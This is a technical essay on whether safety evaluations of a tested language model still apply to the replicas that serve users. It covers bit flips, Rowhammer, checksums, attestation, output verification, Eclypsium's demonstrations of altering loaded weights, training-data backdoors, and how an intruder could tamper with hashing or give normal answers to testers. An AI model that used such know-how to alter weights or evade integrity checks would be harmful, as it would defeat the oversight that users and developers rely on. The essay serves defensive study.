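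A bit can still flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block, and one batch of requests then uses the corrupted data. The researchers measured no slowdown, but they sent one request at a time to a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block out of the GPU, so they treat their measurement as a lower bound on the slowdown.

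*SILK* (2026) checks weights as the processor reads them, which shortens the time between checking a weight and using it. The standard tool for this is a message authentication code, a hash computed with a secret key so that an attacker who changes the data can't compute a matching code. *SILK* hides its check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, which raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, it added 0.41% to execution time, compared with 1.95% for a standard authentication code. It needs extra circuits in the chip, so operators can't add it to the GPUs they already have.

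Yamamoto and Matsuura didn't test an attacker who times a flip to avoid the check. An attacker limited to Rowhammer would struggle to hide a changed weight for long, because each weak cell flips in only one direction, so the attacker couldn't flip it back before the next hash. An attacker who controls the GPU's page table could restore the original value in time, or tamper with the program that does the checking.

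### Matrix checksums

Matrix checksums can detect a wrong calculation, which a hash of the weights can't, and they take much less computation than doing the multiplication twice. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance.

Suppose a model multiplies the inputs A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by the weights B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The product is

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

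and its columns add up to [62, 72]. There is a shortcut to the same sums. The columns of A add up to [4, 6], and multiplying that by B gives

[4, 6]B = [4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72]

If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 114, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, which reveals the error. The difference of 64 is the size of the error. A similar check on the rows would fail for the second row, and the row and column together identify the wrong entry.

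Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, point out that plain row and column sums miss errors that cancel within both rows and columns. If the product came out as [[24, 17], [38, 55]], every entry would be wrong by 5, yet every row and column would have the right total. Their method adds information that can locate and repair errors. It detected every fault they injected on an H100, across seven kinds of fault and four matrix sizes. In a medical language model with INT8 weights, it eliminated all the silent corruption they observed but reduced throughput by 30%.

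A more serious gap, for anyone relying on a tested model, is that the check misses errors already present in the weights. Suppose a bit flip changes the 8 in B to a 9 before the multiplication. The processor multiplies correctly and produces [[19, 24], [43, 54]], with column sums of [62, 78]. The shortcut uses the same wrong weight and also gives [62, 78], so the check detects no error.

To catch this, the operator needs a reference value from the tested file. The rows of the original B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by those two numbers gives the row sums that AB should have:

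1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93

The rows of the faulty product add up to 43 and 97, so the check correctly fails. In a real model, the check needs one stored reference number for every few thousand weights. The operator has to compute these numbers before any weight can change and keep them somewhere safe.

### Rounding errors and the alarm threshold

The example uses whole numbers, which computers add exactly. With floating-point numbers, the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the software must ignore differences below some threshold.

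The classical threshold is *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the rounding error of the number format. The theory behind it requires *Ku* to be at most 0.01. With *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in FP32, but 4 in FP16 and 32 in BF16, so the theory gives no usable threshold for the 16-bit formats that most models use.

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) ran about 20,000 fault-free BF16 multiplications and recorded nearly 80 million differences between the two sums that the checksum compares. Khosla extrapolated from these to a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications, then flipped one bit at a time in the results.

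| Flipped bit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| One of the top four exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| One of the lower four exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| One of the top four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| One of the lowest three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

The check also missed all 400 cases where two or four of the lowest bits flipped at once. Overall, it caught 76% of the single exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. Some of the flips it missed probably made a number smaller, which can't change the sum by more than the number itself.

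Each of Khosla's multiplications had 4,096 rows, enough to process 4,096 tokens. A model with 80 layers and seven large multiplications per layer would need 560 of them to process that many tokens. At one false alarm per million multiplications, it would have a false alarm about once every 7 million tokens, or about every two hours for a replica that processes 1,000 tokens per second. Operators could tolerate this, because the software only has to repeat the flagged multiplication. But Khosla calibrated the threshold on one type of GPU with random inputs, and other systems would need their own thresholds.

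Results on real faulty hardware are worse. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their 15 defective machines, using FP32 because the BF16 version raised false alarms on healthy machines. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors too small to distinguish from rounding. Later researchers suspect that the faults occurred outside the matrix multiplications, where checksums of this kind could not have caught them, however well calibrated.

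Checksums also add more overhead in practice than the arithmetic suggests. *Not All Errors Are Equal* explains that language models in use spend much of their time waiting for memory, and checksums add more memory traffic. The paper's method therefore protects only selected calculations. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults with a fraction of the overhead of full protection.

### Limits on the size of values

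A simpler defence is to reject values that are too large. An operator could record the range of weights in each layer of the tested file and check for any weight outside it. This would detect a flip that turned 0.05 into 3,276.

Range limits help against random faults, because the most damaging flips usually produce enormous values, but they offer little protection against an attacker who expects them. Two known attacks, Guo and colleagues' single flips and OneFlip's backdoor, work without an unusually large weight.

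Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, applied a limit to the results of each layer. Each entry in a matrix product combines a row of inputs **x** with a column of weights **y**, and a mathematical rule called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

|**x** · **y**| ≤ ‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖

Here ‖**x**‖ is the length of **x**, the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the earlier example, the row [3, 4] has length 5 and the column [6, 8] has length 10, so the entry can't exceed 50, and 114 must be an error. The limit equals the true value here only because the row and column are proportional. In a real model, it is usually far above the true value.

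Despite this, in four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the limit was 99% as effective as a recent form of checksum at detecting faults. It added less than 5% to the running time, compared with 6–13% for the checksum. Neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs. The similar detection results suggest that the checksum was also catching mainly large errors.

The limit did much worse in the router of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B, where it was only 55% as effective as the checksum. A small error there can send a token to the wrong expert without producing an unusually large number.

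Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the results of the multiplications, as Khosla did, so neither study measures how often these checks would catch a changed weight. Like the checksum, the limit can miss a weight that grew before the software calculated ‖**y**‖, because the larger weight also raises the limit. A faster version of the method calculates lengths such as ‖**y**‖ once at the start, which could help reveal later changes.

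### Screening machines between jobs

Operators screen their fleets for defective machines by giving them work with known correct results. The cloud provider that supplied Ma and colleagues' machines runs stress tests and a small training run, whose exact results it has already computed, when it installs a machine. It tests the machine again whenever a customer returns it. The tests fix the order of every operation, so a healthy machine should reproduce the known results exactly, and a mismatch is good evidence of a fault.

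The main limitation is that the provider can't test a machine while a customer is using it. A machine that becomes defective in use, as some of Ma and colleagues' machines did, may therefore go undetected for months during a large training run.

ByteDance has given two estimates of the share of defective GPUs that such tools catch, 30% and 70%. Intermittent faults take many runs to detect. Testing the ByteDance GPU that failed one run in 50 would require about 114 runs for a 90% chance of seeing a failure.

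Screening doesn't detect a flipped weight in an otherwise healthy machine, because the customer's model has stopped running before the tests start. It also doesn't protect against Rowhammer, which works on machines without the defects that screening tests for.

### Doing the calculation twice

After checksums performed poorly in their tests, Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect silent corruption in training. Repeating everything would double the computation, so they propose adding one "shadow" replica to a training run. At each step, the shadow replica processes the same inputs as one of the regular replicas, and the software compares their gradients. Google used a related method for Gemini, in which standby machines scanned for silent corruption.

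With 100 regular replicas, one shadow replica would add 1% to the hardware and check each regular replica once every 100 steps. It would quickly find a GPU that made an error at every step. But if a GPU made an error in only one step out of 1,000, the shadow would take 100,000 steps on average to catch it. Ma and colleagues didn't build the system, so it has no measured detection rate.

A repeated calculation should run on different hardware, because a defective chip can produce the same error twice. Operators can save money by repeating only the most sensitive parts of the computation, as TrainSDC does with queries and keys.

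Comparing results with a second machine also works for a model in public use, provided the second machine loads its own copy of the tested file. If it copies the weights from the running replica, it also copies any flipped bits, and the results match despite the fault.

Checking a random sample of requests is weak protection against a backdoor. If an operator repeats 1% of requests and an attacker triggers the backdoor ten times, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of those ten requests.

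### What attestation measures

In confidential computing, a program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose memory the operating system can't read. The hardware can sign a record of the software it measured, called an attestation, which lets a remote user check the software before sending data.

The attestation doesn't necessarily cover the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the measurements are hashes of the program's image. In their reference design, this program is a general model loader, which receives the key to decrypt the weights only after its attestation passes. Because the same loader can run many models, the attestation identifies the loader rather than the model. The loader could also hash the weights as they arrive, but that would only show which weights it loaded.

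According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU has its own attestation report, which identifies its firmware and driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. These measurements don't change if a bit later flips in GPU memory. For attestation to cover the weights in use, the attested program would have to keep hashing them in GPU memory and sign each new hash.

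Published accounts differ on whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs restrict which programs can read the weights but store them unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same for the H100, a Hopper GPU, but reports that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its memory.

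Encryption alone wouldn't make bit flips harmless; the hardware would also need an integrity check. With common encryption methods, one flipped bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the hardware decrypts it, replacing eight 16-bit weights with random values. An attacker could no longer choose the new values, but at least one of the eight weights would almost certainly have a 1 in its top exponent bit, so even a flip that would normally do nothing could ruin the model.

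NVIDIA's version of confidential computing assigns the entire GPU to one customer, which gives some protection against Rowhammer but not against accidental flips. Lin and colleagues note that this keeps other customers' data out of the same memory bank, and their attack on model weights requires a shared bank.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

An operator could also compare the running model's answers with those of a trusted copy, but fault-free copies can disagree too, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

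The order of additions depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times, always picked the most likely token, and still produced 80 different outputs. Special software can fix the order of additions so that identical hardware gives identical results. An operator whose machines are all identical could then treat any difference as a fault, but a customer comparing several providers usually can't.

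Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method allows for rounding differences. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they should make the same choice whenever the model picks among likely tokens. The verifier runs the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each point. On healthy systems, more than 98% of tokens match. The method scores each mismatch by how strongly the trusted copy preferred its own choice. Checking an answer this way is typically three to five times as fast as generating it, and the verifier needs to check only a sample.

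With false alarms limited to 1%, the method almost perfectly detected a model running with 4-bit weights instead of BF16 after about 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit key-value cache, a subtler change. A second version compares compressed internal values instead of tokens. It detected the 4-bit model after two tokens, but the provider has to record and send those values.

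Small faults were harder to detect when several types of GPU counted as healthy. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score then couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a simulated bug that affected one token in 100. Combining the scores differently restored good detection.

In a test with one simple attacker, who used a cheaper version of the model and adjusted its randomness to hide the switch, Token-DiFR detected the switch but an older measure did not.

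The tests didn't include bit flips. Using 4-bit weights changes nearly every weight slightly, so small differences accumulate across ordinary answers. A flip that ruins the model should be even easier to detect. A backdoor is much harder to detect because it may leave ordinary answers unchanged. The verifier would have to sample an answer that the backdoor changes, where the mismatch should be obvious.

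Cryptographic proofs could avoid sampling by showing that every answer came from a fixed set of weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) to produce the proof for one token from Llama 2 7B.

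## Whether tests of one copy still hold for the model that runs

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. This result applies to the copies that serve the public only if they behave like the copy the testers used. That assumption combines five claims, any of which could be false.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The server starts from the tested file | A hash or signature that matches the developer's | Anything that happens after the check |
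| The server loads the file correctly and uses the tested settings | Attestation of the loading program and a record of the settings | Attestation may not cover the weights or the settings |
| The weights stay unchanged in memory | Error-correcting memory and repeated hashing | Changes between checks, or an intruder who controls the checking program |
| The computer calculates correctly | Checksums and repeated computation | Errors that are very small or very rare |
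| All of this is true of every replica | Checks on every replica | Replicas that nobody has checked |

A matching hash is very good evidence that the file is the same as the developer's original, but an operator has to check it every time the server loads the model. In August 2026, NVIDIA patched a serious flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own machine, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour without relying on a hardware fault.

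Tests of a few replicas are weak evidence about the rest. If a share *q* of all replicas is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all healthy is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After one replica is found healthy, up to 95% of the fleet could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 are found healthy, up to 1% could still be faulty, which is 100 replicas in a fleet of 10,000. If only one replica in that fleet is faulty, the operator would have to test 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it, even with a test that always exposes the fault.

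When developers trust test results from one copy of a model, they are relying on the systems that make the copies alike, and how far to trust those systems depends on how often they fail.

### An estimate for random faults

For random flips in the weights, the expected number of altered replicas at a given moment is about

*R* × *f* × *p* × *T*/2

where *R* is the number of replicas, *f* is the rate of uncorrected flips per replica per hour, *p* is the share of those flips that change the behaviour in question, and *T* is the number of hours between reloads. The formula divides *T* by two because a flip can happen at any point between two reloads, so on average it lasts for half the interval.

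If a fleet of 10,000 replicas has one uncorrected flip per million replica-hours, it has a flip every 100 hours on average. If one flip in a thousand matters, the fleet has one that matters every 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. With a reload every week (168 hours), such a flip lasts 84 hours on average, so the expected number of replicas with one at any given time is 84/100,000, or 0.00084.

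If the replicas share the work equally, about one answer in 12 million comes from an altered replica. There would be no such answers for years, and then one replica would run with altered behaviour for half a week. At 100,000 answers a day, it would give about 350,000 answers in that time, though the fault would probably not affect most of them.

All four inputs are illustrative. An operator knows *R* and *T*, but the fleet records don't measure *f*, and the experiments with random faults don't measure *p* for refusals of dangerous requests. The result is proportional to each input, so a mistake in *p* matters as much as the same mistake in *R*:

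| Change to the inputs | Expected number of altered replicas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00084 |
| 100,000 replicas | 0.0084 |
| One flip in 20 matters | 0.042 |
| One reload a year | 0.044 |
| A hash every minute, with a reload after any mismatch | 0.00000008 |

For memory with ECC, the illustrative *f* of one flip per million replica-hours is probably too high. Memory failures interrupted Llama 3's training once per 290,000 GPU-hours, or about seven times per million hours for a replica on two GPUs. That *f* would therefore mean one silent flip for every seven failures that stopped the program. When the Toronto group hammered a card with ECC on, it found one silent error for every 94 detected ones. Hammering isn't ordinary wear, but at that ratio the expected number of altered replicas would fall to about 0.00006. With ECC off, every flip goes uncorrected, and *f* could be much higher.

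Defective processors look like a bigger problem than flipped weights. Reloading the model doesn't repair a defective GPU, so the number of affected replicas depends on how long defective GPUs stay in service. ByteDance found 13 defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or about 0.7 per million hours for a two-GPU replica. If an operator screens the fleet every 60 days and each round catches 30% of the defective GPUs, a defective GPU stays in service for an average of 60 × (1/0.3 − 1/2) = 170 days, and about 30 of the 10,000 replicas have one at any moment.

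If one in a thousand of these defects changed relevant behaviour, the expected number of altered replicas would be 0.03, about 36 times the figure for flipped weights. The true share may well be larger, since a defective GPU can make errors repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that inference exposes defects as often as training does, and that every defect has the same chance of being caught in each round of tests. A GPU whose defect the tests can't trigger would stay in service much longer.

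### Why the estimate fails for chosen faults

An attacker flips only bits that matter, which raises *p*, the chance that a flip matters, from one in a thousand to nearly one. The hourly rate of flips, *f*, is also not steady, because it is zero until somebody attacks and then depends on the attacker's skill and access.

Reloading the weights also helps less against an attacker who stays on the machine. The GPUThor attack took about four days to prepare but under two minutes to run, so such an attacker might be able to repeat it after each weekly reload.

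Faults chosen by an attacker differ from random flips mainly in that they can affect many replicas together. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance at any moment that an intruder controls the system that distributes the model to all 10,000 replicas. The expected number of altered replicas is then 0.01, about 12 times the estimate for random flips. The expected number is also a poor measure of the harm from an attack, because an attacker may need to alter only the one replica that serves a particular customer.

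### Eclypsium's changes to loaded weights

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration about whether weights stay unchanged in memory, which did not use Rowhammer. *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a component with enough privileges can alter a model in memory after the normal checks have finished. Eclypsium calls the difference between the verified file and the running model an "integrity gap".

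The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations in which Eclypsium changed a model's weights remotely. In one, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute, users wouldn't notice it, and governments could use it against particular users.

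Geller (2026) writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine that runs the model. According to the company's report, an attacker could also bias a coding model towards unsafe software components or weaker security checks. This might be harder to notice than bad medical advice, because untampered models also write insecure code.

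NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That is consistent with the demonstration, because a protection that works well can still be switched off. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which assigns responsibilities in confidential computing, the host machine's operator has no access to unencrypted weights or decrypted memory. NVIDIA says inference with this protection runs at up to 98% of normal speed, so performance is a weak reason to leave it off. The protection wouldn't stop a fault inside the GPU, though, because the hardware that does the arithmetic has to handle the weights unencrypted. Multiplication needs direct access to their values, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out.

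Both companies have a commercial interest in this area. Eclypsium sells a monitoring service for AI servers that compares devices with a database of over 30 million known-good pieces of device software. It joined NVIDIA's programme for startups in December 2025, according to an Eclypsium press release (2025). NVIDIA sells the confidential-computing hardware, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings.

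The basic result is easy to believe, because a program with full control of memory can write any value there. The evidence that an attacker can change one opinion and leave the rest of the model intact is weaker, because it consists of two altered answers. Guo and colleagues' attempt to change two factual answers apparently also harmed the model's general knowledge.

### Anthropic's software and configuration faults

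A served model can also get worse while its hardware works normally and nobody attacks it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that degraded the answers of the company's Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Main period | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Weaker answers |
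| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Bug in the compiler for TPUs | From 25 August to 4 or 12 September, depending on the model | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000.

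The compiler bug shows that a model with correct weights can still compute wrong results. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some steps to FP32 for speed. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the choices. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause.

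The symptoms resembled those of an intermittently defective chip. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's engineers had the opposite problem and mistook bad GPUs for software bugs.

Neither hashing the weights nor error-correcting memory would have found anything. Attestation would probably have passed, since the server was running the software Anthropic had meant to install.

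In the worst hour, the routing fault affected a share of requests about two million times as large as the illustrative estimate for bit flips. A weaker answer is much less serious than a failure to refuse a harmful request, and the postmortem doesn't report that the models became less safe. But ordinary changes to software and settings seem to make the model the public uses differ from the one testers examined far more often than random bit flips do.

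Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. McAllister attributes this partly to insensitive tests and to Claude's frequent recovery from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at many of the conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the team found the problem only after many user complaints. The diagnosis still took time. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two faults on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three.

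InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it applies "strict equivalence standards" across the Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips that run Claude. This makes the assumption that replicas are equivalent an explicit standard for engineers to try to meet. The three bugs show that Anthropic didn't always meet it, and that a routine test may miss the failure. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve users. Mike Hearn, a critic quoted by InfoQ, thought the company was relying too much on evaluations and should have had more tests of individual software components.

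Similar problems returned in March and April 2026, this time without any fault in the servers running the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the products built on Claude. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug kept clearing it on every turn for the rest of the session. The third added an instruction to write less, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but it lowered the score by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

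In these cases users got a worse assistant even though the weights and the calculation were both correct. Published benchmarks can therefore go out of date without any change to the weights. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) called it deceptive to publish benchmarks run with one set of instructions to the model and then change those instructions without telling anyone.

### Fault budgets in cars and industrial equipment

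Engineers who build brakes and industrial controls have long had to decide how many random hardware faults are acceptable. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, has levels A to D (ASIL). Both limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Limit for a function in continuous use |
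|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour |
| SIL 2 | Below 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3, ASIL B and C | Below 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4, ASIL D | Below 10<sup>−8</sup> |

In the illustrative fleet, one replica has a harmful flip at a rate of *f* × *p* = 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, which is within the strictest limit. The rate for the whole fleet is 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, just too high for SIL 1. The standards set limits for a single safety function in a single system, so the figure for one replica is the closer comparison. Failures add up across large car fleets too. A million cars driven 400 hours a year, each exactly at the ASIL D limit, would have four dangerous failures a year between them. However, a failure in one replica could affect more people than a failure in one car, because a replica may answer thousands of people and a car carries only a few.

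The replica meets the strictest limit only because of the guess that 999 flips in 1,000 are harmless. A safety engineer would have to justify that number. Where a component is too complex to analyse, IEC 61508 generally accepts treating half of its failures as dangerous. That would raise the replica's rate to 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which satisfies SIL 2 but exceeds the limit for ASIL B.

Vehicle designers must also show how they will catch faults. For ASIL D, at least 99% of the relevant failure rate must come from faults that can't cause the dangerous failure by themselves or that a safety mechanism handles. Error correction and repeated hashing might reach that level for stored weights. Calculation errors are harder to catch, and neither Khosla's checksum nor ByteDance's offline diagnostic tools came close to 99%.

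A safety mechanism must also act before the fault causes harm, which for brakes can mean within a fraction of a second. Reloading a model once a week is too infrequent to protect a ten-minute conversation. Designers also specify a safe state in advance, such as switching off a driving aid and warning the driver. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is probably taking the replica out of service.

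The numerical limits cover random hardware failures. For design mistakes such as a compiler bug, both standards rely on rules about how engineers develop and check a system, because nobody can give a sensible hourly rate for a mistake that is already there. Deliberate attacks need a separate security analysis, which the car industry covers in its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Developers of language models could separate the same three kinds of failure. Defining a dangerous failure would be harder, since a changed word may matter in one conversation and not in another.

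### How much priority these risks deserve

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that governments and companies neglect the risk that somebody secretly changes a model. Outages cost companies money, which gives them a reason to keep service reliable, and a detailed RAND report already covers the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent framework for integrity, which they define to include the training data, the weights and the systems that run the model. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, argues that nobody can vouch for a model without also vouching for the chips it runs on.

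Sceptics can reply that hardware faults are rare, that harmful ones are easy to see, and that an attacker with enough access to cause one could do something worse instead.

The evidence supports the claim that random flips are rare in memory with ECC, but gives less support to the same claim about defective processors. The number of past attacks is a poor guide to the number of future ones, because Rowhammer attacks on GPUs date only from 2025 and have improved quickly since.

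A fault is easier to notice when it affects more users. Anthropic's faults affected many servers and put foreign characters into English answers, yet they took more than a week to resolve. A single bad replica would be much harder to spot. Suppose each of 10,000 replicas gives 100,000 answers a day and normally draws ten complaints a day. If a fault spoils 1% of one replica's answers, and one affected user in a hundred complains, that replica's complaints double to 20 a day, but complaints for the whole service rise by only 0.01%.

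Sorting complaints by replica would help, but not immediately. In one day the faulty replica would get about 20 complaints instead of the normal 10, but about 35 healthy replicas would also get 20 or more by chance. After a week the faulty replica would have about 140 instead of the normal 70, and a healthy replica would almost never reach that total by chance. By then a weekly reload would have erased a flipped weight, but it would not have fixed a defective GPU.

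The argument about access is the strongest of the three, but it depends on what the attacker starts with:

| Access the attacker already has | What changing weights in memory would add |
|---|---|
| Permission to run ordinary programs on a shared GPU | A lot, because the attacker isn't supposed to affect other users at all |
| Full control of the host machine | Mainly concealment, because the attacker can already read prompts and rewrite answers |
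| A position inside the company that trains the model | Little, if the attacker can change the model file or its training data |

The sceptics' argument fails for shared GPUs. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* says that home and office users face less risk than those who manage cloud systems, where several customers may use one GPU. But most of the largest models run on data-centre GPUs, on which no Rowhammer attack is publicly known, and an operator that doesn't share its GPUs has removed the easiest way for an attacker to gain access.

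An intruder who already controls the host may still want to hide the attack by changing the weights only in memory, because reloading the model removes the evidence. The intruder could instead rewrite the answers as they leave the server, but that would require another program running all the time, which defenders might find.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger and rank other routes, including hardware, lower. An attacker doesn't need access to a data centre to poison a model, and can instead publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, and a 2025 case in which one person's text in public code repositories weakened the safety training of DeepSeek R1. Poisoning also changes the model file, so the change reaches every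 replica and survives every reload, but testers have a chance of finding it there.

That ranking seems right for a developer deciding where to spend most of its security budget, but it is a weaker reason to skip checks that take little computing time. By the earlier rough estimate, hashing the weights once a minute would take about 1% of a replica's running time and catch nearly all lasting random flips, as well as Rowhammer attacks that change only weights. Continuous tests of the live service take more computing time, but they can also catch configuration mistakes and compiler bugs, which have already reached users. Neither is enough against an intruder with full control of the host, who could tamper with the hashing program and give normal answers to the testers' requests.
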